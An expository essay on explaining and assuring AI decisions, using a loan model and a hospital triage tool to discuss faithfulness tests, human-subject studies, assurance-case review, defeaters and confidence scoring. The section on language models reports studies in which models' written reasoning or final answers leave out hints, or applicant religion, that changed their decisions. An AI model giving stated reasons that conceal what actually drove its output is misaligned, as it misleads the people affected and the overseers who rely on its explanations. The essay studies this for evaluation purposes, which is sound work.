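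The ICO's *What goes into an explanation?* and the Alan Turing Institute's explainability pattern both distinguish process-based explanations from outcome-based ones. Suppose a bank uses a model to refuse someone a loan. The bank might explain the process by telling the applicant that an outside firm tested the model for bias in March, and explain the outcome by telling her that her debts were too high for her income. If a member of staff made the final decision with the model's help, the Institute wants the applicant to learn how and why that person reached it.

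The ICO recommends assurance cases as a way to document process-based explanations. A bank could therefore write an excellent assurance case and still have to tell an applicant the reasons for its decision.

### Who needs to understand what, and when

Three arguments support the goal claim in Ward and Habli's pattern, that a model is sufficiently interpretable in its context:

- **Right method.** The technique explains the right thing and is faithful enough to how the model works.
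- **Right context.** The explanation reaches the right people, at the right time and in the right setting.
- **Right format.** Those people can understand it and find it relevant.

The right kind of explanation depends on who needs it. Developers mostly need global explanations, which help them find gaps in the data and weaknesses in the design before release. A doctor using a diagnostic tool may need a local explanation with every diagnosis. Investigators may need one from a self-driving car only after an accident.

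Ward and Habli apply the pattern to a DeepMind system for diagnosing eye disease. One neural network turns a scan of the retina into a map of its tissues, and a second uses the map to suggest a diagnosis and a referral. Clinicians reason in the same order, so they can compare the map with the scan and notice a mislabelled tissue. Ward and Habli consider the map faithful by definition because it is a working part of the system, not an approximation produced afterwards.

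The design is clever, but the argument for it has gaps. Ward and Habli acknowledge that both networks remain unexplained, so a clinician who sees a correct map and a strange diagnosis cannot find out how the system got from one to the other. The evidence in their example consists of the system's structure and the map, with no test of whether clinicians understood the map or caught more errors with it.

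For a decision about a person, the goal can be divided into three property claims that a team can test separately.

| Property claim | Suitable test | What a good result can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The explanation matches what the model did. | Change the inputs that the explanation cites, then others that it omits, and run the model again. | Influences that nobody thought to vary |
| The recipient understands it. | Ask recipients to predict the model's output in new cases, with and without the explanation. | Whether they can do anything about a wrong decision |
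| The recipient can use it to challenge or correct a decision. | Plant errors in trial cases and count how many the recipients get put right. | People who would never appeal, and bad rules that the model applied correctly |

One of these claims can be true while another is false. The explanation "Your application scored 412 on 300 weighted variables" may be accurate but mean nothing to the applicant. "Your income was too low" is easy to understand, but it may not be why the model rejected her application.

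### A loan model and its simple stand-in

Suppose the bank's model is too complex to read. The bank trains a small decision tree to imitate it, and takes the reasons in its refusal letters from the tree. On 1,000 past applications, the tree and the model reach the same decision 950 times, so the bank reports that its explanations are 95% faithful. These figures are invented, but any measure that averages over all applicants can hide poor results for some of them.

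| | Tree approves | Tree refuses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real model approves | 890 | 10 | 900 |
| Real model refuses | **40** | **60** | 100 |

The tree matches the real model in 99% of approvals, but successful applicants seldom ask for a reason. It matches only 60 of the 100 refusals. The other 40 applicants qualify for a loan under the tree's rules, so the tree contains no reason for refusing them, and any reason in their letters is made up. The overall agreement of 95% is much weaker evidence than it seems, because a rule that approved everybody would agree with the real model in 900 of the 1,000 cases without explaining any refusals.

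With only 100 refusals, the true rate of agreement could also plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 70%.

Even in the 60 matching cases, the tree may have reached the same decision for a different reason. It might refuse people for low income while the real model refuses them for their postcode, and the two would often agree because incomes are lower in some postcodes. The bank can check by raising an applicant's recorded income above the tree's threshold, changing nothing else, and running the real model again. If the model still refuses, the stated reason was at best incomplete. If the decision changes in 45 of the 60 cases, the bank has good evidence for its explanations in 45 of 100 refusals, less than half of what "95% faithful" suggested.

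Changing one input at a time can miss the combined effects of several factors, as the word swaps in the financial news study showed. It can also produce unrealistic applicants, such as a part-time cleaner on a surgeon's salary, and a model's response to them may reveal little about how it treats real applicants.

Researchers knew by 2019 that explanations of this kind could mislead. Ward and Habli cite work by Lakkaraju and Bastani that identified three faults in methods that aim only to match a model's outputs. These methods do not capture cause and effect, they cannot choose between very different explanations that fit equally well, and a small change in the input can greatly change the explanation they give. Averages can also hide failures in real systems. *A multi-institutional study using artificial intelligence to provide reliable and fair feedback* describes a system that rates surgeons'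 skill from video and highlights the moments behind each rating. When it assessed how surgeons handled the needle, its explanations were less reliable for those operating on larger prostates.

### Do language models state their real reasons?

Language models can write out their reasoning before they answer, and a bank that used one might send that text to applicants as an explanation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) distinguishes faithfulness (how accurately an explanation reflects the process behind an output) from plausibility (how convincing people find it). Researchers cannot observe a model's reasoning process directly, so they rely on indirect tests, which often give conflicting results.

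One common test checks whether a model's written reasoning acknowledges a hint that changed its answer. Researchers ask a multiple-choice question with and without a hint that points to a wrong answer, then examine the cases where the model switches to that answer. Young (2026) ran this test in *Lie to Me* on 12 open-weight models with 498 questions. The hints included a Stanford professor's opinion, an answer the model had supposedly given before, and a stolen answer key. Models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases, and their reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. Across models, the rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Across hints, the rate was 79% for the stolen answer key and 36% for the supposed earlier answer.

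These rates depend heavily on the marking method. Young used Claude Sonnet 4 as the main judge. A second method, which searched for keywords and sent unclear cases to three other models, put the overall rate at 82.6%. For the professor's opinion, the two methods gave 54% and 97%. Qwen3.5-27B ranked seventh of the 12 models under the first method and first under the second. A vendor that cites such a score as evidence therefore also has to justify its choice of judge.

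By a rough keyword count, the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, it appeared in 93% of the reasoning and none of the final answers. This result matters more to applicants than the previous one, because those who see only the final answer would not learn about an influence that was plain in the reasoning.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that these tests count incomplete explanations as false. A short text cannot mention everything that affected an answer. They found that much of the reasoning that failed the hint test passed other tests, such as whether the model's answer changed when they replaced the reasoning with three dots. When they sampled repeatedly, one small model mentioned the professor's hint at least once within 16 attempts in close to 90% of cases,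 but two others stayed below 50%. Extra attempts hardly helped when the hint was in the question's metadata.

The objection is a good reason not to treat every omission as proof that the rest of the reasoning is false. It helps the bank much less, because an applicant receives one explanation, not 16, and cannot contest a factor that explanation leaves out.

Planted hints, such as an answer attributed to a professor, are also artificial because they do not usually appear in real inputs such as loan applications. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on realistic decisions, including 2,500 synthetic loan applications. They made pairs of applications that differed in one respect, such as the applicant's religion or the formality of the writing, and looked for differences that changed the decision but were missing from the model's stated reasons.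 Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than matched applicants from majority religions. When the decision differed within a pair, it cited religion only 12.4% of the time. In one pair, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem for one applicant but as outweighed by good credit for the other. Gemma 3 27B favoured formally written applications by 4.4 percentage points.

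This is strong evidence that reasonable-sounding financial reasons can leave out something that affected the decision. Finding no omissions would be weaker evidence that the reasons are complete. The method tests only the factors that another language model proposes, and it caught 85% of the secret biases that Arcuschin and colleagues instructed a model to follow. Some of the edits to the applications may also have changed more than the intended detail.

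Explanations that omit things can still be informative. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured how much a model's explanation helps an observer predict its answer in a similar case. They used 7,000 pairs of cases, most of them drawn from real datasets on subjects such as heart disease and income, which avoids the problem of invented people. Their measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

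gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If observers predict 80% of a model's answers correctly without its explanation and 86% with it, the gain is 30%, because their error rate falls from 20% to 14%. Across 18 models, the gain ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than explanations other models wrote for the same answer, even when the other models were stronger.

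But between 5% and 15% of explanations led all the observers to a wrong prediction. For example, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue straight into four men instead of swerving into four women, and its stated reason was a principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

### Do explanations improve people's decisions?

Mayne and colleagues' observers were other language models, so their results do not show what a nurse or a borrower would learn. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) sets out a version of the test that includes people, who predict a model's outputs before and after seeing its explanations. This test gives better evidence of understanding than a survey, because people can feel that they understand when they don't.

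Most experiments instead measure whether people who see an explanation make better decisions. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, a controlled study by Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), 240 people judged whether used cars were reasonably priced or overpriced. Each saw 16 listings with advice from GPT-5.1, and half the participants also received written explanations with the advice. The researchers chose the listings so that the advice was right 75% of the time.

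| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the advice when it was right | 69.9% | 74.6% |
| Overrode the advice when it was wrong | 40.0% | 37.7% |

Explanations raised the share of correct decisions by about three percentage points because people followed good advice more often. They did not catch more of the bad advice, and the small drop in the second row could be chance. If people changed their behaviour in the same way with an AI that was right only half the time, the gain would shrink to about one point. The best of the four groups made the correct decision 66.9% of the time, less often than the AI, so every group would have done better by always agreeing with it.

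Whether explanations help people seems to depend heavily on the task. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), 27 people attempted visual puzzles. Seeing the AI's answer raised their accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%. Then seeing an explanation left accuracy at 48.8% but made them more confident. In another experiment, 80 people answered questions from a law school admission test with an AI that was right 60% of the time. Those who saw only its answers scored 48.5% and recovered from 27.5% of its errors, while those who also saw ChatGPT-5's explanations scored 72.5% and recovered from 47.5%. A plausible reason is that explanations help most when people can verify them, and a verbal argument is easier to check line by line against the question than a written account of a visual pattern.

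Results from medicine are mixed. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) had 101 American radiologists diagnose 20 cases each. Those who saw GPT-4's step-by-step explanations were 7.2 percentage points more accurate than those who saw its diagnosis with little or no explanation. But asking GPT-4 to explain itself step by step also raised its own accuracy from 75% to 80%. In cases where the AI was equally accurate in every group, the explanations had no significant benefit. That comparison left out many of the cases where AI help made the most difference, and the step-by-step group was still more accurate after a statistical adjustment for the AI's correctness. Whether an explanation was correct had little effect on whether the radiologists followed the advice, which weakens the claim that they understood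 it.

Other trials with doctors found smaller gains. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports that AI predictions raised 35 neurosurgeons' accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Highlighting the important parts of the image raised it only to 88.5%, and that further gain could be chance. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* reports that the average accuracy of 76 dermatologists rose from 79.9% to 82.7%, though 34 improved and 20 got worse.

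To test whether the content of its explanations matters, a team could copy a control from *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*. In ten cases, the researchers shuffled the factors in the explanations and their stated contributions without telling the clinicians. If people decide just as well with scrambled explanations, the real ones are reassuring them rather than improving their decisions.

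### Testing whether people can appeal

None of these experiments tested whether an explanation helps anyone overturn a decision. The Turing Institute's explainability pattern includes the ability to challenge a result, but providing an appeal form shows only that an organisation tried to make challenges possible.

A bank could run a trial with 100 applications that the model refuses only because of a planted mistake, such as a repaid debt recorded as still owed. Volunteers would play the applicants and have documents showing the correct information. Half would receive the bank's standard letter, and half would receive a letter with specific reasons. The reviewers who handle appeals would not know which cases were part of the trial.

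Suppose that, of the 50 volunteers given specific reasons, 35 notice the mistake, 20 appeal and 15 get the decision reversed. The bank could truthfully report that 75% of appeals succeed, but 35 of the 50 wrong refusals would still stand. The more useful figure is 15 out of 50, compared with the result for the standard letter. The trial should also include correct refusals, since reviewers who approve every appeal would otherwise get a perfect score.

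An unfaithful explanation can cause an appeal to fail. If a model refused an applicant because of her postcode but her letter gives her income as the reason, she will send payslips and be refused again. She also needs to know where to send her evidence. The ICO therefore includes "responsibility explanation" among its main types of explanation, which covers whom to contact for a human review.

The trial would miss people who give up and try another bank, because volunteers know they are expected to read the letter. It would also miss complaints about the rules. If the model marks applicants down for a gap in employment, a woman who spent two years caring for her father has no factual mistake to correct. She needs a reviewer with the authority to make an exception or change the rule, and a bank that claims its decisions are open to challenge should show that it has one.

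### When reliability should count for more

Some people think this effort is misplaced, at least in medicine. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* reviews the arguments and quotes the view that any preference for less accurate models "carries risks to patient health and welfare". The hospital faced this choice with a simpler triage model, which nurses could explain more easily but which missed 44 additional seriously ill patients. Most patients would presumably prefer the more accurate model, even if it were harder to explain.

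The review also includes the rebuttal that technical accuracy is not enough to improve patients' health, partly because people respond differently to an algorithm's output than to their own judgement. This is true, but it is mainly a reason to measure patients' outcomes. If a trial showed that patients did better with an unexplained tool, the rebuttal would be weak.

People who are owed reasons have a stronger case for explanation. A refused applicant may accept that the bank's model is right 95% of the time and still want to know whether she is in the other 5%, which she cannot learn from an average. In citizens' juries that the ICO helped commission, most participants thought that explanations of AI decisions should be similar to human ones in contexts where humans would usually give them. This limited demand leaves room for unexplained systems where nobody would normally expect a reason.

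An eye clinic can also get better evidence of its system's reliability than a bank can. If the clinic's system misses a disease, later examinations will often reveal it, so the clinic can learn how reliable the system is for all kinds of patients. A bank finds out whether the people it approved repay their loans, but not whether the people it refused would have. Its evidence of accuracy is therefore weakest for refused applicants, who have the strongest claim to an explanation. The bank could lend to a random sample of those it would normally refuse and see how many repay, but until it does, telling refused applicants that the model is accurate gives them little reason to trust it.

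## How an assurance argument can be checked

The bank could report its model's accuracy correctly and still be unable to justify its decisions to the people it refused, because the accuracy was measured on other applicants. A reviewer of an assurance case has to catch failures like this, in which every document is genuine but the documents do not support the claim. Careful reading is often not enough. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) reports that an air traffic control safety case can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. It adds that reviewers who have to find the argument in so much material may end up commenting on its presentation instead of its reasoning.

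The GSN standard uses a four-stage review procedure by Tim Kelly. The reviewer works out what the argument is, checks that the diagram follows the rules of the notation, checks that it contains enough detail to judge the argument, and then tries to defeat the argument. Most of the difficulty is in judging the content. A reviewer can ask whether the claim is precise, whether the lower claims together imply the higher one, whether each warrant holds, whether the evidence is genuine and current, and what would defeat the argument.

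### Five questions for a one-line argument

Suppose the vendor of the triage tool offers the hospital a new version and argues that "the model is fair because it was trained with a fairness constraint". This is close to Burr and Leslie's example of a weak case. A fairness constraint limits how much a chosen fairness metric can differ between groups during training. The vendor's only evidence is the training log. The figures for this example are invented.

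The claim is imprecise. The hospital set a five-point limit on the gap in missed cases, but "fair" could refer to any fairness metric, so the vendor could pick whichever one suited the results.

The lower claim does not imply the higher one either. To complete the argument, the vendor would have to add the premise "Every model trained with a fairness constraint is fair," which hardly anyone would accept once they saw it written down.

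The vendor could fall back on a narrower warrant, that this constraint makes this model fair. Suppose the constraint required the model to rank the same share of each group as low-risk. Of 1,000 patients from better-off districts, 100 are seriously ill, and of 1,000 from the poorest districts, 200 are. The model satisfies the constraint by ranking 600 patients in each group as low-risk. But it gives that ranking to 5 of the 100 seriously ill patients from better-off districts (5%) and 30 of the 200 from the poorest (15%). This gap of 10 percentage points is twice the hospital's limit. The constraint may even have widened the gap, because the model had to give as many low rankings to the sicker group as to the healthier one.

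The log could be genuine but out of date, because the vendor may have changed the model after training, for example by compressing it to run faster. Even a current log records only effort, so a test on new patients is much more informative. If the hospital tested the tool on 800 seriously ill patients from the poorest districts and 2,400 others, and required the whole 95% interval for the gap to stay below five points, a tool with a true gap of 1.5 points would have about a 90% chance of passing, compared with about 2.5% for a tool with a true gap of five points.

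### The repaired argument

The hospital can replace the vendor's argument with five claims, all of which it needs.

| Claim | Evidence | A doubt to answer |
|---|---|---|
| The test patients, and the information entered about them, resemble those in the department now. | A comparison with last month's arrivals | A neighbouring hospital may have closed since the test. |
| The records of who became seriously ill are equally reliable for both groups. | Senior doctors' rereading of a sample of notes with the addresses removed | Poorer patients may have shorter notes. |
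| On the test patients, the gap in missed cases stays below five points, allowing for chance. | A test report: 60 of 800 missed (7.5%) against 144 of 2,400 (6%), with a 95% interval from about −0.6 to 3.6 points | Somebody may have run several tests and reported the best. |
| The vendor did not use the test patients to build the model. | The hospital's log of who had access to the data | The vendor may have received the same records under an earlier contract. |
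| The department runs the version that passed, with the same settings. | A check of the installed software against the tested copy | The vendor may be able to update it remotely. |

A reviewer can check whether the five claims are enough by trying to imagine a case where all of them are true but the goal claim is false. Suppose the first claim had covered only the patients and not the information entered about them. A busy nurse might then enter three measurements where the test records contained eight. The patients would match those in the test, but the tool would have much less information to work with. This is why the first claim covers both the patients and the information entered about them.

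None of the five claims mentions the fairness constraint. The vendor may have had good reasons for using it, and the log can stay in the description of how the vendor built the model, but the hospital no longer relies on the log.

### Three kinds of defeater

Eliminative argumentation is a method of building confidence in a claim by listing the reasons to doubt it and removing them one at a time. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases (2024)* explains that it divides defeaters by what they attack:

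- **Rebutting defeaters** are reasons to think a claim is false. For example, the tool might have missed nine of the last 40 seriously ill patients from the poorest districts.
- **Undermining defeaters** are reasons to distrust the evidence, such as a test report that leaves out patients who died before anyone recorded their address.
- **Undercutting defeaters** are reasons why the conclusion might not follow even if the evidence is sound. The vendor's argument has one, because a model can satisfy the constraint and still miss far more patients in one group.

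A team can answer a defeater with more evidence, which may have defeaters of its own. If the hospital answers the worry about short notes by having doctors reread 200 of them, a reviewer can ask who chose the 200. The process ends when nobody can raise a doubt worth pursuing, so when it ends depends on who reviews the argument. Resolving nine of ten listed doubts does not make a claim 90% likely, because the tenth may be enough to defeat the claim and the list may be incomplete.

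### Assurance 2.0

Robin Bloomfield of City St George's, University of London, and John Rushby of the research institute SRI have built a fuller method on similar ideas. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) combines a plain-language explanation of why a system has its claimed properties with strict reasoning and a systematic search for defeaters. In their 2025 paper, *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, reviewers first check the logic and the support for each step, then look for defeaters, and only then consider putting numbers on any remaining uncertainty.

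Each step of the argument should be deductive as far as possible, so that the higher claim must be true if the lower claims are. Any conditions that a step depends on go into a "sideclaim", where reviewers can look for a weak warrant. Deductive steps leave most of the uncertainty in the evidence, where Bloomfield and Rushby separate what was measured from what the measurement is supposed to show. In their example, the measured claim is that software tests reached a specified coverage of the code, and the useful claim is that the program contains no unreachable code. The vendor blurs this distinction by treating "the training process met the constraint" as if it meant "the model is fair".

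*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to an argument that a frontier AI model poses no unacceptable risk of helping with cyberattacks. An open defeater, meaning an unanswered doubt, leaves the claim it applies to and every claim above it unsupported, so a single one can block the whole case. The team must then refute the doubt, change the system or the argument, or assess the risk and accept the doubt as residual. The paper suggests starting with defeaters that are likely to prove correct, easy to investigate, or likely to force large changes.

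The rule makes it harder for a team to hide an awkward objection, and the search for objections helps counter confirmation bias. But the team can still wrongly call an inconvenient doubt negligible, and sometimes nobody can tell whether a doubt is negligible. For example, part of the cyber case relies on detecting new kinds of AI-enabled attack within a day. If some doubt remains about detection, the method requires assessing the risk, but Barrett and colleagues point out that the harm from attacks nobody has foreseen is hard to assess.

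### What formal logic can check

Software can do some of the logical checks once somebody has translated an argument into a formal language. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP (2024)* does this for Assurance 2.0 cases with a reasoning engine called s(CASP). In general, formal logic can show that a conclusion does not follow from its premises, that two claims contradict each other, or that an argument is circular. These checks help with an argument that has hundreds of claims, where a person can easily lose track.

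Logic has to take the premises as given. With its extra premise, the vendor's argument becomes:

1. The vendor trained this model with a fairness constraint.
2. Every model trained with a fairness constraint is fair.
3. Therefore, this model is fair.

This argument is valid and would pass a formal check, although its second premise is false. Logic also cannot establish that the training log is genuine or that the team has thought of every important hazard.

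A related problem arises when a word changes meaning within an argument. In an example from Barrett and colleagues, "uplift", the help an AI system gives an attacker, has a stricter meaning in the higher claims than in the claims that support them. If the translator uses one symbol for both meanings, the software will not detect the difference.

Graydon, in *Formal Assurance Arguments*, doubts that formalisation will improve assurance arguments, or improve them enough to justify the cost. He also warns that it could limit who can read them. This would be a serious loss for the hospital, where a nurse can dispute the sentence "the information entered resembles what we enter now" but probably not the same claim in a logic program. Formal checks therefore work best alongside a readable argument. According to *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases (2025)*, tools for assessing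 assurance cases mostly check structure and offer limited help with content and evidence.

### Why confidence shrinks on the way up

Suppose the hospital's reviewers are 95% confident in each of the five claims. They might expect to be about 95% confident in the goal claim too, but the argument needs all five claims to be true. If the claims are independent, the probability of that is

0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77

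The true figure could be lower or higher if the claims are connected. Imagine 100 hospitals with equally good cases, where each claim is false at five of them. If no hospital has more than one false claim, 25 hospitals have a broken argument and only 75 have a sound one. If all the false claims occur at the same five hospitals, 95 have a sound one. So the probability that all five claims are true lies between 75% and 95%. The lower limit comes from adding up the doubts:

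1 − (5 × 0.05) = 0.75

The tool could also meet its goal by luck when one of the claims is false, for example if the department runs an untested version that happens to be just as good. The argument therefore guarantees at least 75% confidence in the goal claim, provided the five claims imply it. To guarantee 95%, the reviewers would need 99% confidence in each claim.

Barrett and colleagues worked through a small part of the cyber case, the claim that the developer would detect a new kind of attack and take the model offline within seven days. Three claims support it: monitoring detects the attack within a day, staff update the safety case within five days, and the developer shuts down the model within one more day. For illustration, they gave the evidence for these claims probabilities of 60%, 90% and 80%, and gave four supporting conditions between 70% and 90% each. Multiplying all seven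 probabilities gave about 17% for the overall claim, and adding up the doubts gave a lower limit of zero. To reach 95% overall, each of the seven would need to be about 99.3%, which they think would be extremely difficult.

The calculation was more useful for deciding what to do next. Resolving a doubt about detection raised the detection figure from 60% to 85% and the total from 17% to 25%. Resolving a doubt about shutdown raised the shutdown figure from 80% to 90%, but the total only to 20%. A developer with time to investigate only one of them should probably start with detection, even if it doesn't trust the exact numbers.

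### Objections to confidence scores

Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, reviewed 12 techniques for scoring confidence in an assurance argument. Most of their inventors had shown only that the technique gave a plausible answer in an example, and only two techniques came with any empirical assessment. Graydon and Holloway then looked for cases in which each technique would give an implausible answer, often by making small changes to its inventors' own example, and found at least one such case for nine of the 12.

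Some of the techniques use weighted averages, which look reasonable but can give misleading scores. If the hospital's reviewers were 99% confident in four of the claims but knew that the department was running an untested version, an equally weighted average would still give about 79%. That is higher than the 77% for five fairly well-supported claims, even though the test results would provide no evidence about the version in use.

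Graydon and Holloway also worry that decision-makers will trust a number because it looks rigorous. They conclude that the techniques that produce such numbers need further validation before anyone uses them to help decide whether a critical system should enter service.

Bloomfield and Rushby accept some of this criticism. They previously proposed multiplying probabilities and adding up doubts, but no longer recommend either for general use. The resulting scores for the top-level claim are always very low and mostly don't reflect how the argument works. A thorough team that splits one claim into ten smaller ones can get a lower score than a team that leaves the claim whole.

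Their new method uses different formulas depending on why a step has several lower claims. Suppose engineers look for the same fault by running a program and by analysing its code, each with a 90% chance of finding it. Multiplying these chances would wrongly give 81%, which is lower than for either check alone. If the checks miss faults independently, the fault has only a 1% chance of escaping both. If they always miss the same faults, the second check adds nothing and the chance stays at 10%, so the reviewer has to judge how different the two checks are. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence (2026)* similarly warns against pooling evidence without considering whether it could fail for a common reason.

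Bloomfield and Rushby say that their new method is not vulnerable to Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples, partly because reviewers check the logic before they calculate anything. The untested version would fail that check and never receive a score. They also argue that words can mislead as badly as numbers. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, American decision-makers interpreted the phrase "fair chance" in different ways. But they concede that numbers contributed to the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, because managers relied on risk estimates that understated the uncertainty while engineers had serious concerns about the seals.

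This is a good reply to the counterexamples, but Graydon and Holloway also asked for controlled experiments or historical studies, which a better formula cannot replace. Barrett and colleagues found it hard to produce credible numbers, but thought that trying to do so could improve a safety case by showing where it was weak. A hospital could use scores to find such weaknesses without making "above 90%" the threshold for switching the tool on.

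Barrett and colleagues propose obtaining the initial probabilities by asking several language models to act as a panel of experts, since others could repeat the exercise and inspect the models' reasons. This would make the process more transparent, but it would not show that the estimates were accurate, and models trained on similar text may all make the same mistake.

### How well people find faults

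Much of the evidence about human reviewers comes from case studies. In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Greenwell, Holloway and Knight examined three industrial safety cases and found that logical fallacies were common and followed recurring themes. They compiled a list of these fallacies for authors and regulators to look out for. The study shows that real safety cases contain errors a trained reader can find, but it does not measure how many such a reader misses.

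The outside review of Google DeepMind's scheming safety case has the same limitation, because nobody knows how many faults it missed. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* reports that two reviewers each examined the logic of a different branch, then criticised each other's work. The team found an incomplete top claim, poorly defined terms, missing warrants and unresolved defeaters.

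Two reviewers who read the whole case separately could roughly estimate how many faults they have both missed. Suppose the first finds 12 faults, the second finds ten, and six are on both lists. The second reviewer has then found half of the faults that the first found. If the second reviewer also found half of all the faults, there are about 20 in total. Together the reviewers have found 16, so about four remain. The true number is probably higher, because some faults are much easier to spot than others, and the ones that both reviewers miss are likely to be the hardest. Planting known faults in a copy of the case would measure more directly what share of faults reviewers find, but only for the kinds of fault that were planted.

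### Language models as authors and reviewers

Language models can now draft an assurance case in minutes, so reviewers may soon have many more to read. *An Agentic RAG and Evaluation Framework for Assurance Case Generation (2026)* reports that most approaches rely on what the model learned in training instead of the product's own documents. The resulting arguments can follow all the rules of the notation while being unsound or factually wrong, so a reviewer who mainly checks the format would pass them. *Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis (2026)* found that model-written cases connect their claims in a different pattern from human-written ones. This may help identify whether a person or a model wrote a case, but not whether the case is sound.

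Yu and colleagues had GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash review four assurance cases, using three styles of instruction and a separate prompt for each of Kelly's four stages. They ran each combination five times, which produced 960 reviews. A human assessor rated how coherent, informative and useful the reviews were.

The models gave the cases similar average marks, mostly close to the middle of a five-point scale, but seldom agreed on individual cases. Yu and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is one for perfect agreement and about zero when raters agree no more often than expected by chance. It ranged from −0.16 to 0.15 and was negative in nine of 12 comparisons. Kappa can be low when most marks fall within a narrow range, so the disagreement may be less serious than it looks. Still, a team could not assume that the other models would agree with one model's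 mark.

In a safety case for an infusion pump, which delivers drugs to patients, DeepSeek-R1 correctly identified that the claim "'Overinfusion' is mitigated" had no support and suggested suitable evidence. But a second claim accidentally had the same label, and Gemini reported that both lacked evidence, although the second had plenty. Models also referred to parts of a case that did not exist and missed parts marked as unfinished. Simple prompts tended to produce generic advice, and detailed instructions made the suggestions much more useful.

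The study did not measure what share of all the faults each model found, and its usefulness ratings reflect one person's judgement. All four models are now well behind the best available, and newer ones probably make fewer simple mistakes. The models also objected to references to outside documents because nobody had given them the documents. A stronger model would not solve this problem, because no reviewer can judge a test report without seeing it.

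Suggesting defeaters may be a safer job for a model than giving a verdict, because a person can easily discard a silly doubt. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters (2026)* concerns using software to assess the doubts as well. That would save time, but if both programs missed the same kind of problem, a person would have no reason to suspect it.

### Testing whether evidence is sufficient

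A common shortcut is to check that each claim has a document attached. *DEMM-Bench* (Solozobov, 2026) tested how badly this can fail for AI agents, which are systems that act by using software tools. After an agent does something harmful, such as deleting files, an investigator needs to know who authorised the action, which rules applied and what the agent was allowed to do. The paper used 64 artificial cases built from eight kinds of record. Eight cases were complete, and each of the other 56 was missing something important or contained a contradiction.

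| Checking method | Cases accepted | Accepted wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Accept if there is a log of the agent's steps | 56 | 48 |
| Accept if there is a signed or tamper-evident record | 40 | 32 |
| Accept if four standard kinds of document are all present | 8 | 0 |
| Judge each required fact separately | 8 | 0 |

The first method wrongly accepted 86% of the 56 insufficient cases, which amounted to 75% of all cases. The method that judged each fact separately accepted none of the insufficient cases, but it was right about only 56% of the facts. On questions about what the agent was permitted to do and what it actually did, the method was right 25% of the time. An investigator could therefore use it to detect that something was missing, but often not to identify what was missing.

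These figures are weak evidence about real records. Checking that four standard documents were present also sorted every case correctly, without considering their contents, so the results depend heavily on how the artificial faults were made. Solozobov also built the benchmark around his own theory of which facts matter, and he warns that this could favour his method. The benchmark is more useful as a design for other tests. A regulator could remove one essential record from a copy of the hospital's case and see whether the auditor notices.

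Moghaddam (2026), in *Compliance-by-Construction Argument Graphs*, proposes to build such checks into the writing of an argument. A language model drafts a network of claims linked to evidence, and a separate program with fixed rules accepts or rejects it. The rules cover five things:

- Every claim has evidence or carries a label as an assumption that a person must approve.
- The evidence comes from an authorised source.
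- The argument includes all the required steps.
- No claims contradict each other unless the argument records the conflict.
- A record shows which model, prompt, sources and human edits produced each part.

If the draft fails, the program reports the reason, and the model or a person tries again. This would stop a model from adding a claim with no source and let an auditor trace who approved what. But Moghaddam goes too far in saying that unsupported claims cannot enter the record. A program can confirm that the claim "the model is fair" links to an authorised training log even when the log does not support the claim, so the vendor's argument could satisfy all five rules. Moghaddam acknowledges that linking claims to sources does not guarantee that they are correct, and offers worked examples instead of a trial with real reviewers.

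### When to reopen a case

A sound argument can become unsound even if no one edits it, so *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends stating in advance which changes or observations should restrict a system's use or require new checks. The hospital's five claims make this fairly easy.

| Event | What the hospital should recheck |
|---|---|
| The vendor releases a new model version | The version in use and the test results, and whether the vendor has since trained on the test patients |
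| The department gets new patients or new staff | Whether the test patients and the information entered still match |
| A patient whom the tool ranked low collapses in the waiting room | The records for that patient, then any claim that the incident casts doubt on |
| The gap in missed cases exceeds five points | The goal claim itself, and whether to suspend the tool in the meantime |

The first event can be hard to notice if the hospital rents its model, as Lee and colleagues also note. The contract should require notice of changes, or the hospital should have its own way to detect them.

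The goal claim allows some missed patients, so an incident can occur even if the case is right. But it may also reveal a defeater that nobody had considered. If the patient had no fixed address, for example, the hospital might discover that its test left homeless patients out of both groups.

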